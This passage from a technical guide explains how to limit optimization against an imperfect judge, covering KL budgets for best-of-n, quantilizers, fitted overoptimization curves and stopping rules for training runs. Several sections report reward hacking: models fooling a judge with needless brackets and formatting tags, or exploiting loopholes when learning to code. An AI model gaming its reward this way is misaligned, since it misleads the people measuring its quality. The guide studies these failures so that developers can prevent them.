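(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}.

The first term applies the original calculation to everything ranked below the winning answer, and the second treats the winning answer as a single outcome. In the two-answer example with sixteen candidates, ε is 0.5 and the estimator gives the correct 0.69 nats. The company would run best-of-n several times per question, look up each winner's probability and average the results. The estimate never exceeds the value given by the original formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. Single estimates can vary widely when the best answers are rare.

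Overestimating the KL divergence is safe when the company converts a limit in nats into a number of candidates, because the assistant then moves less than the limit allows. It is unsafe when the company converts a number of candidates into a limit. If the company finds that quality peaks at sixteen candidates, records this as 1.84 nats and uses that as the limit for a training run, training may move the assistant much further from the reference system than best-of-16 did.

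### A limit on how much likelier any output can become

Best-of-n also has a guarantee that holds for every answer, not just on average: no answer can become more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. This is because best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the answer's probability in a single draw. The same bound holds for any group of answers, with or without ties, and for the softened versions.

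If the assistant reveals another customer's account number once in a million answers, best-of-100 reveals one at most once in ten thousand, even if the judge gives such answers its highest score. A KL limit alone gives a much weaker guarantee. Best-of-100 stays within 3.62 nats of the reference, but another system at the same divergence could reveal an account number 31 percent of the time. Heavy-tailed errors are dangerous under a KL limit because a system can concentrate its probability on rare, high-scoring answers in this way.

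The guarantee is useful only for failures that are already rare in ordinary answers, and the company has to know how rare they are. Suppose its employees check 1,000 ordinary answers and find no leaked account number. They can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, so the rate with sixteen candidates could be as high as 4.8 percent. For a failure that already occurs in two percent of answers, the guarantee rules out nothing at n = 100, because the limit is 200 percent.

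### Quantilizers

An older proposal, the quantilizer, builds the search around such a limit. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for powerful AI systems whose goals might omit something important. A quantilizer ranks the reference's possible outputs by proxy score and returns a random one from the top fraction q. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference, and every other output becomes impossible, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q).

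MIRI's *New paper* (2015) shows that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the reference, and one that picks from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. Likewise, the expected cost of best-of-n is at most n times that of the reference. If wrongly promised refunds now cost the company an average of 2 cents per answer, they will cost an average of at most 32 cents per answer with sixteen candidates.

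One way to build a quantilizer is to keep drawing until an answer reaches a threshold that a share q of the reference's answers meet, which takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami and colleagues analyze this method and compare it with best-of-n. Their formulas give the following results if there are no ties:

| Method | Greatest increase in any answer's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a new reference answer | Average draws |
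|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 times | 1.84 | 94.1% | 16 |
| Quantilizer, top 1/16 | 16 times | 2.77 | 96.9% | 16 |
| Quantilizer, top 16% | 6.3 times | 1.84 | 92.0% | 6.3 |

The better method depends on what the company wants to limit. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Taylor's result that a quantilizer achieves the highest proxy score for a given limit on the increase in any output's probability. At equal KL divergence, however, best-of-n does better. A threshold also has to suit each question. If one answer in five meets it on a routine billing question, the divergence is 1.6 nats. If one in a thousand meets it on an unusual complaint, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

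The cost guarantee requires that hidden effects can only be harmful. *When to use quantilization* shows that it fails if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. The reference's average might then look harmless only because large benefits offset large harms, and the top-scoring fraction might contain mostly the harms. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects on more practical grounds that the number of draws grows as 1/q while the amount of optimization grows only as log(1/q). Safety also depends on the reference rarely producing anything dangerous, which is hard to establish for a language model. These objections apply equally to best-of-n.

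### Searches that the formula does not cover

The formula applies to one choice among complete, independent outputs of the reference system. Suppose the support assistant becomes an agent that handles a refund in ten steps, such as finding the account, reading the policy and writing to the customer. The company allows 40 evaluations per refund. It could run the whole task 40 times and keep the best run, or draw four options at every step and continue from the best one.

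Choosing once among 40 runs gives at most 2.7 nats. For choices made step by step, Beirami and colleagues prove that the limit is the formula's value for one step multiplied by the number of steps. Four options give 0.636 nats, so the limit for ten steps is 6.4 nats, the same as for choosing once among nearly 1,600 complete runs. Choosing among four options at each of ten steps takes 40 evaluations, as many as choosing among 40 runs, but it can combine good options from different steps, while whole-run selection can only pick one of the complete runs. Stepwise selection also generates less text, equivalent to only about four full runs.

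Selecting among four candidates at each of ten steps, instead of among 40 whole runs, also changes the limits on rare failures. A failure that requires a particular choice at all ten steps can become 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely with stepwise selection, compared with 40 times with whole-run selection. But if the failure happens within one step, stepwise selection can be safer. Suppose that each step carries a risk of at most p, whatever happened before. Stepwise selection raises this to at most 4p per step, or 40p over ten steps. Without selection, the risk for a whole run could be as high as 10p, and choosing among 40 runs could raise it to 400p.

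The conversion doesn't cover a search that modifies earlier winners. If an optimizer rewrites the best prompt so far, the fortieth candidate comes from a long series of edits, not from the original system. Even if the optimizer chose among its rewrites at random, the prompt would drift away from the original, and the number of candidates doesn't limit that drift. Training is similar because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence during reinforcement learning grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows as the logarithm of the number of candidates.

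The formula also means something different when the company uses the search to choose one prompt for all future customers. If it draws 40 prompts independently from a prompt-writing model and keeps the best, 2.7 nats limits how far the choice of prompt moves from that model's usual output, but not how far the assistant's answers move from its current ones, since all 40 prompts could change them completely.

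Choosing among prompts also distributes risk differently from choosing among answers. Suppose one candidate in a hundred promises refunds that customers are not entitled to, and the judge always prefers it. If the candidates are answers, best-of-40 gives the false promise to about a third of customers. If they are prompts, there is about a one-in-three chance of choosing one that puts the promise in every answer, so all customers receive it.

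## Setting a KL budget from a fitted performance curve

The company can now convert a limit in nats into a number of candidates, but it still has to choose the limit. One way is to measure true quality at several distances from the reference, fit a curve and set the limit at the distance where the curve peaks. Gao and colleagues developed this method in 2022, and several later studies copied their design.

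### A gold model in place of human raters

Fitting such a curve takes many measurements, each precise enough to detect small differences in quality. Human raters would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues measured quality with a gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues then trained their proxies, which were reward models, much as a company would train a judge. A language model from the GPT-3 series, already trained to follow instructions, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90 percent of these pairs to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimized the language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimization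 proceeded. They rescaled the gold scores so that the reference averaged zero and one unit equaled one standard deviation.

They plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

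R is the gain in gold score over the reference. The coefficients α and β differ between proxies and between search methods.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error in the judge's score. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, true quality rises half as much as the score, but it never falls. Noise of this kind lowers α. Gao and colleagues attribute β, which produces the fall, mostly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, a judge may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

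The formulas come from trial and error, not theory. The one for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it is probably wrong very close to the reference. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which removes the problem, but its predictions at larger distances were much less accurate.

### Locating the peak

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so

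d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), and the gain at the peak is α²/(4β).

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the peak's location, not its height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), KL = exp(2α/β − 2), and the gain at the peak is β × d.

The formulas also give the KL at which the whole gain is lost, which is four times the KL at peak performance for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

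A curve with two free coefficients can fit past data without predicting new data, so Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula on results they had not yet seen. They chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data accurately predicted the new gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated from small distances to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had not chosen that formula before collecting the later data. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

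The curve is an average over many questions, and single questions can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a remark about tornadoes (−0.34), and with 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole (0.55). The gold model, which is only a substitute for human judgment, thus gave the pothole definition a higher score than the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out the gold model's errors.

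### How wrong the fit can be

Suppose the support company fits the best-of-n formula to its assistant and finds α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the conversion formula, a budget of 4 nats allows 147 candidates per question.

Now suppose the company misjudges β as 0.20. The fitted peak moves to d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the budget grows to about 1,400 candidates. The actual gain there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.5), or 0.94, so the company loses only 6 percent of the possible gain. In general, the share lost under the best-of-n formula is

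(d/d\* − 1)²,

where d\* is the true peak. An error of 25 percent in d therefore costs 0.25², or about 6 percent.

The mistake would lower quality only slightly, but the company would generate nearly ten times as many answers as it needs. An error in the other direction loses less quality and uses less computation. If the company misjudges β as 0.30, it draws 42 candidates and loses less than 3 percent of the gain. Even a budget of 2 nats, or 19 candidates, would keep 91 percent of the gain.

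Errors of this size can easily arise. Dividing the gain by d gives α − βd, a straight line, so two measurements are enough to fit both coefficients. With the true values above, best-of-4 gains 0.64 and best-of-16 gains 0.90. If the company measures the first exactly but overstates the second by 5 percent, its fitted peak is at 6.2 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. Understating the second by 5 percent instead puts the peak at 2.9 nats, or 46 candidates. The fit is this sensitive because both measurements lie well short of the peak.

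Measuring the curve further from the reference system takes a lot of computing time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and, in one version, reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They measured best-of-n up to 12,500 candidates, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, even with an automatic gold model in place of human raters.

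How forgiving a misjudged budget is depends on which formula describes the system. The following figures assume that α is right and β is 20 percent too low, as in the example:

| Formula | True peak (nats) | Fitted peak (nats) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 4 | 6.25 | 6% |
| Best-of-n | 10 | 15.6 | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 9.3 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 29 | 21% |

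The losses are larger for reinforcement learning because β appears in an exponent, so a small error in β moves the fitted peak far. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the same misjudgment would put the budget exactly where the gain has fallen back to zero.

The data may not show which formula is right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. A company in this position could not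 tell whether it would lose 6 percent of the gain or twice that if it misjudged β by 20 percent.

### Preference data and the size of the budget

A fitted curve applies only to the judge it was fitted for. If the company trains a new judge on more comparisons, it should be able to search further before the judge's errors dominate, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of data affects α and β. In their experiments, more data helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

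Aouad and colleagues supplied a formula in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{ln M, K}).

The smaller of K and ln M limits the gain. When K is below ln M, a larger budget raises the gain but more data does not. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization can't help because the data contains too little information about which answers are best.

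The theory treats post-training as a selection problem. It assumes a large stock of possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random share p of the stock is relevant to each prompt. Comparisons collected for one prompt also help with others when p is high, but most are useless for a new prompt when p is low.

An upper bound follows from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. Nobody has any information about the others, so the best anyone can do is pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln m). Allowing for the cases in which no compared answer is relevant, and combining this with the limit that the KL budget imposes, Aouad and colleagues obtain

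gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The lower bound comes from a method of collecting data that guarantees a large gain. The method takes √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks these answers completely. About p√(2M) of the ranked answers are relevant to a new prompt. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the gain is close to σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Both bounds also hold when the preference labels are noisy.

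To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

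For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M. The fit was nearly as good for the larger proxies and somewhat worse with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The gold scores for each prompt's answers were visibly skewed, so the formula doesn't seem to depend much on the assumption of normal distributions.

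The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy. When the labels were noisy, it explained slightly more of the variation than a linear fit in √(ln M). Additional data has sharply diminishing returns under either formula. If p = 1, the theory predicts that 500 times as many comparisons, the full range in the experiment, would raise the gain by only about 40 percent.

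Aouad and colleagues also give advice on the budget, which is to set K near ln(pM). With a smaller budget the company gives up possible improvement, and with a larger one it risks overoptimization. The advice is hard to apply with any precision. For p = 1 and M = 300,000, the theory gives these values:

| Quantity | KL (nats) | Candidates for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, ln(p√(2M)) | 6.7 | about 2,100 |
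| Advice, ln(pM) | 12.6 | about 815,000 |
| Upper bound, ln(1 + 2pM) | 13.3 | about 1.6 million |

The guaranteed and maximum gains differ by a factor of only √2, which is why Aouad and colleagues call the bounds tight, but the corresponding budgets differ by a factor of two in nats and almost 800 in candidates. The value of p is also unknown. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, ln(pM) falls from 12.6 to 5.7 nats, which corresponds to about 800 candidates.

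Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold scores, so they tested how high the peak is but not whether it lies near ln(pM). Their largest n corresponds to 8 nats, so a peak at 12.6 nats would have been outside the range they tested.

The theory may be more useful for adjusting a budget the company has already calibrated. Each doubling of the comparisons adds 0.69 nats to ln(pM) and 0.35 nats to the lower bound, whatever p is. If quality peaked at 4 nats with 10,000 comparisons, a reasonable first guess for 20,000 would be a peak between about 4.3 and 4.7 nats. The company would still have to check that guess, because the theory bounds the achievable gain but does not predict where a particular judge's curve will turn down.

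### Stopping a training run at a KL limit

A training run has no candidate count to limit, so the company has to measure the divergence during training. At regular intervals, it samples answers from the model being trained and uses their probabilities under that model and the reference to estimate the divergence. It stops training when the estimate reaches the limit and keeps the last saved version whose estimate was below the limit.

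The company can also estimate when this will happen, because the divergence of an unpenalized run grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that has moved 2.5 nats after 100 steps should reach 10 nats after about 200.

A KL penalty is the more common way to restrain training. It subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the proxy score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, for a suitable weight, this is mathematically equivalent to maximizing the score under a fixed limit on the divergence, but nobody knows beforehand which weight corresponds to which limit.

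One solution is to adjust the weight during training. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the rule

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.2 × e),

where e is the relative difference between the measured KL and a target, cut off at ±0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 15, the relative difference is 0.5, which the rule cuts to 0.2, and the weight rises by 4 percent. At that rate it takes 18 updates to double, so the model can stay beyond the target for some time. A company that wants a firm limit still has to stop the run or discard versions that exceed it.

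### Does a penalty do more than stopping?

Gao and colleagues compared training runs with different penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, with the same gold score as an unpenalized model passing through that distance, so its effect was like that of stopping early. The penalized models earned higher proxy scores at a given distance, which made the gap between proxy and gold larger. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments.

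Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), itself penalizes large differences from a recent version of the model, which indirectly slows drift from the reference. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than explicitly penalizing that drift, though they did not know why.

The two methods can also produce different models with equal gold scores. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that if penalized models reach higher proxy scores at the same distance, they must have learned something different. So they might behave differently on prompts outside the test.

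Other sources disagree with the original finding. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization with a penalty alone only by using a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced quality. When they instead trained against five reward models and took the lowest score, or subtracted a term for disagreement among the models, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably reduce quality.

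*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. They trained models of three sizes to follow instructions and used early stopping throughout. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer rose from 26.3 percent to 44.2 percent without a penalty and to 52.8 percent with one. The penalty also helped the two smaller models. These results show that adding a penalty can improve on early stopping alone. They don't show that a penalty beats a KL limit, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run according to its win rate in training, not its distance from the reference model.

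In a summarization task with a gold model, periodically replacing the reference in the penalty with the current model gave better results than a fixed reference at any penalty weight tested. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. Two models at the same distance from the starting point can therefore differ in quality depending on how they were trained, so a fitted curve is valid only for the training procedure that produced it.

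Whether to limit KL at all depends on how easily a model can exploit the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues trained two models on grade-school mathematics problems, either with a rule that checks the final answer or with a small language model as judge. The models' accuracy on new problems was as follows:

| Source of the reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
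| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model but limited the smaller model's improvement. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model lost almost all its ability. In the smaller model's unpenalized runs with the judge, accuracy peaked early and then declined as the model learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, so stopping at the right point would have avoided some of the damage.

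This difference helps explain why developers have been dropping the penalty for tasks with checkable answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites large training runs that omitted it and one team's argument that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. The support company's judge is a proxy that a model can exploit, so a limit still makes sense there.

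A KL limit also doesn't correct the judge's flaws. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a method that estimates which answers resemble the reward model's training data and discourages the others. That method avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than those at which training with a KL penalty failed. A judge's reliability evidently depends on the direction of change as well as the distance from the reference. A KL budget has to be small enough for the direction in which the judge fails first, so it also rules out safe changes in other directions.

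### Limits in steps, and rules that watch outcomes

For training runs, a developer can also set the limit in steps. The simulator of Deng and colleagues predicts a range of times at which a model learning to code will begin exploiting loopholes in most of its answers. A cautious developer could stop at the 20th percentile of that range, before the model reaches that point in four out of five simulated runs. The rate of exploitation before training is not enough to set this limit, because some models that exploited loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The order of the training problems also matters. Moving from easy to hard problems made exploitation worse. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose a better order and trained for almost twice as long before the model mostly exploited loopholes.

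EvalStop, the 2026 stopping rule mentioned earlier, needs no forecast. It tests the model at regular intervals on the task that matters, stops the run after two consecutive declines and keeps the best version. In simulated workloads, it caught about 99 percent of the runs that exploited the reward and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. A budget set in advance, like any fixed stopping point, can stop healthy runs along with exploiting ones. A rule that stopped runs at 65 percent of their planned length, in the middle of the range where the simulated peaks lay, caught every exploiting run but also stopped about 65 percent of the healthy ones.

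These results come from artificial curves with declines modeled on the findings of Gao and colleagues, and real runs may be less regular. The rule also depends on precise evaluations. The declines ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, and when the random error in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.12, the rule missed 30 percent of the exploiting runs.

Waiting for more declines guards against such errors but leaves less time in which stopping is useful. In workloads with about 96 exploiting runs, the rule stopped 127 runs when it required one decline, 93 when it required two, 57 when it required three and 2 when it required four. The simulation evaluated each run at every 15 percent of its length, and most runs ended before a fourth decline could occur. If the support company can pay for only a few rounds of expert grading per run, it will often have to act on one bad result or rely on the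 KL limit.

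## Setting the number of candidates from a labelled sample

A fitted curve depends on its formula, and a small error in one coefficient can move the peak a long way. For best-of-n, the support company can avoid using a formula by having its employees grade one pool of answers. It can then calculate the average true quality for every number of candidates up to the size of the pool.

### How one pool gives the whole curve

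As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u be an answer's place in the judge's ranking, from 0 to 1. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that place. The winner among n candidates has density n·u^(n−1), so average true quality with n candidates is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Gui and colleagues build their calibration method on this identity. Q does not depend on n, and the company knows exactly how the weights change with n, so it has to estimate Q only once. Rescaling the judge's grades makes no difference as long as their order stays the same.

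Suppose that true quality averages 0.4 for answers in the lower half of the judge's ranking, 0.7 from the median to the 98th percentile, and 0.1 in the top two percent, where the judge's favorite flaws collect. The winner falls below a level u with probability uⁿ, so

V(n) = 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

| Candidates (n) | Winner from lower half | Winner from middle | Winner from top 2% | Average true quality |
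|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 25% | 71% | 4% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6% | 86% | 8% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 85% | 15% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0% | 72% | 28% | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0.41 |

Quality peaks at four candidates. With sixteen, it is slightly lower than if the company generated only one answer and sent it.

An additional candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. Gui and colleagues use this to calculate what one more candidate is worth. Each step up or down in Q counts with weight uⁿ(1 − u), which is the chance that the first n candidates all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. In the example, Q rises by 0.3 at the median and falls by 0.6 at the 98th percentile, so going from n to n + 1 candidates changes quality by

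0.15 × 0.5ⁿ − 0.012 × 0.98ⁿ.

The fourth candidate adds 0.007 and the fifth subtracts 0.002. Gui and colleagues also prove that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises once and then falls, the company can stop at the first candidate that doesn't help. If Q has several turning points, perhaps because easy questions peak early and hard ones late, stopping there could miss a higher peak.

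### Which errors produce a peak

Quality can fall with more candidates only if Q turns down somewhere, so that some higher-scoring answers are worse than answers ranked below them. Gui and colleagues analyze when this happens in a simple model where the judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, and true quality stays within a fixed range. A very high score can then come from an excellent answer or a large error, and which is more likely depends on how fast errors become rarer as they get larger.

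- With Gaussian (normally distributed) errors, each additional point of error is rarer than the last by a growing factor. The highest scores therefore go to the best answers, and quality keeps improving, though very slowly.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, each additional point is rarer by the same factor. Beyond a certain level, a higher score reveals nothing more about quality, so quality levels off. If half of all answers are right (1) and half wrong (0), and the errors have a scale of 1, it levels off at 73 percent right.
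- With heavy-tailed errors, a huge error is hardly rarer than a large one. An extreme score then reveals almost nothing, and quality returns to the average of a single answer. If any number of candidates does better than one, there must be a finite peak.

Errors of the heavy-tailed kind are also the ones that, as Kwa and colleagues proved, a KL limit may fail to restrain.

Quality can peak at a small number of candidates. Gui and colleagues calculated the peak for answers that are right half the time, with errors following Student's t-distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. Quality peaked at 5 candidates with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly moved these peaks. With 30 degrees of freedom, simulated quality was still rising at 512 candidates. A better judge also delays the peak. With very heavy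 tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32. The fall in quality after the peak also shrank, from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

In practice, a judge's errors probably depend on quality, and then even Gaussian errors can make best-of-n choose worse answers as candidates are added. If scores vary more at one quality level than at the others, the highest scores will come from that level once there are enough candidates. When that level is the worst one, best-of-n ends up doing worse than a random choice. A judge that usually compares answers correctly can still cause a decline. In one simulation of this kind, the judge ordered 83 percent of pairs correctly, but quality peaked at 32 candidates and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations.

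Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ₀ but a larger standard deviation σ₀. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

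n = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)].

This gives the order of magnitude at which selection turns bad, not the exact peak. If right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about 3,000 when they have one of 1.25. Because a small difference in spread changes the result so much, theory alone is unreliable for predicting where a particular judge will fail.

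Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop without grading any answers. They fit two normal curves to the scores, assume that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers, and stop at the crossover that the formula gives. This would save the company a lot of work, but the assumption fails when the judge tends to score wrong answers higher, which is when the company most needs a limit. Gui and colleagues tested a different statistic that also uses only scores, the spread of the highest ones. It was worse than guessing at predicting where a limit would help, scoring 0.36 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A statistic based on labels scored 0.98.

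### Choosing a cap on one half and testing it on the other

With labels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the same number of answers, K, from the reference system for each question in a sample, and score them with the judge.
2. Establish the true quality of each answer.
3. Sort each question's answers by score and average the true quality at each rank over all questions. Answers with tied scores share their average.
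4. Calculate V(n) for every n up to K.
5. Split the questions into two halves. Choose the cap on one half and measure on the other how much it gains over using all K candidates. Then swap the halves.

For the fourth step, count how often each rank wins. Suppose a pool has four answers per question, and their average qualities, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. There are six ways to draw two answers from four. The top-ranked answer wins in three of them, the next in two and the next in one, so

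V(2) = (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6)/6 = 0.57.

The same calculation gives V(1) = 0.50, V(3) = 0.50 and V(4) = 0.40, so two candidates are best. In general, the weight of rank j is C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This method uses every possible draw from the pool, so it is much less noisy than running best-of-2 once per question.

The split in the fifth step keeps luck in the choice of the cap from inflating the measured gain.

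Gui and colleagues applied the procedure to their 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, with 32 answers per question. If the top-scoring eighth of answers (four out of 32) was worse on average than the whole pool, they capped the number of candidates at the best of eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept all 32. On the halves not used to choose the cap, this raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points over always using 32. The gain was 9.2 percentage points for the six pairings whose full samples met the condition for a cap. Those six account for practically the whole overall gain, because the procedure left most of the others at 32 candidates.

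A simpler check, measuring how often a reward model orders two answers correctly, would have identified the same risk almost as well. This accuracy predicted the benefit of a cap with a score of 0.97, and none of the six flagged models exceeded 54 percent. If the support company finds that its judge orders pairs barely better than chance, it has good reason to limit the search before estimating any curve.

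A softer selection rule did about as well as the cap. It drew all 32 candidates and picked one at random, with higher-ranked answers more likely to be chosen. Gui and colleagues tuned the strength of this preference on the same labeled half. The gains were 0.0068 over all 65 pairings and 0.092 over the six flagged ones, and the two methods could not be distinguished on this data. The cap takes less compute, since a cap of two requires only two answers per question and the softer rule always requires 32.

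The warning sign can miss a narrow flaw. In the worked example, the top eighth of answers has an average quality of 0.60, against 0.54 for all answers, so the rule would impose no cap. The company would draw 32 candidates and get a quality of 0.41 instead of the 0.63 it could have had. Checking the top sixteenth, which averages 0.51, would catch the problem. Gui and colleagues tried sixteenths, eighths and quarters on their data and found little difference. The company could also skip the warning sign and take the highest point of the estimated curve, but it would then respond to noise more often.

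The expected noise depends on the number of questions. In a separate study of 500 mathematics problems with 256 answers each, Gui and colleagues clearly detected a fall of six percentage points after the peak, but not falls of about one point. Where the fall was clear, different ways of smoothing the data all put the peak at three or four candidates. For the same reward model in its normal setup, where no fall was clear, the estimates ranged from 6 to 45. A few hundred questions are thus enough to locate a peak followed by a large fall, but not one followed by a slight fall, though misplacing the peak does little harm in that case.

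That study needed 128,000 labels, which is feasible when a program can check the answers but not when employees have to. With 200 questions and 32 answers each, the support company would still have 6,400 answers to grade. For eight or more candidates, the winner comes from the lower-ranked half of the 32 answers at most 0.12 percent of the time, so employees could grade only the upper half, plus a few random answers to estimate the quality of a single draw. They would need the lower half only to compare very small values of n.

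A pool of 256 answers per question can't justify a cap above 256 candidates, even if quality is still rising at that point. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to K candidates, another curve is practically identical up to K but later turns toward its own single-draw average, however low that is. For example, if the 0.01 percent of answers that the judge ranks highest are worthless, one of them is selected only 2.5 percent of the time with 256 candidates, but 63 percent of the time with 10,000. Adding questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't extend it to more candidates, since each question still has only 256 ranks. Gao and colleagues could extrapolate beyond their data only because their formula happened to keep holding.

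### Solving for the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by solving an equation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, treats n as a continuous number and looks for the point at which the slope of V(n) is zero. Differentiating the weights n·u^(n−1) gives the condition

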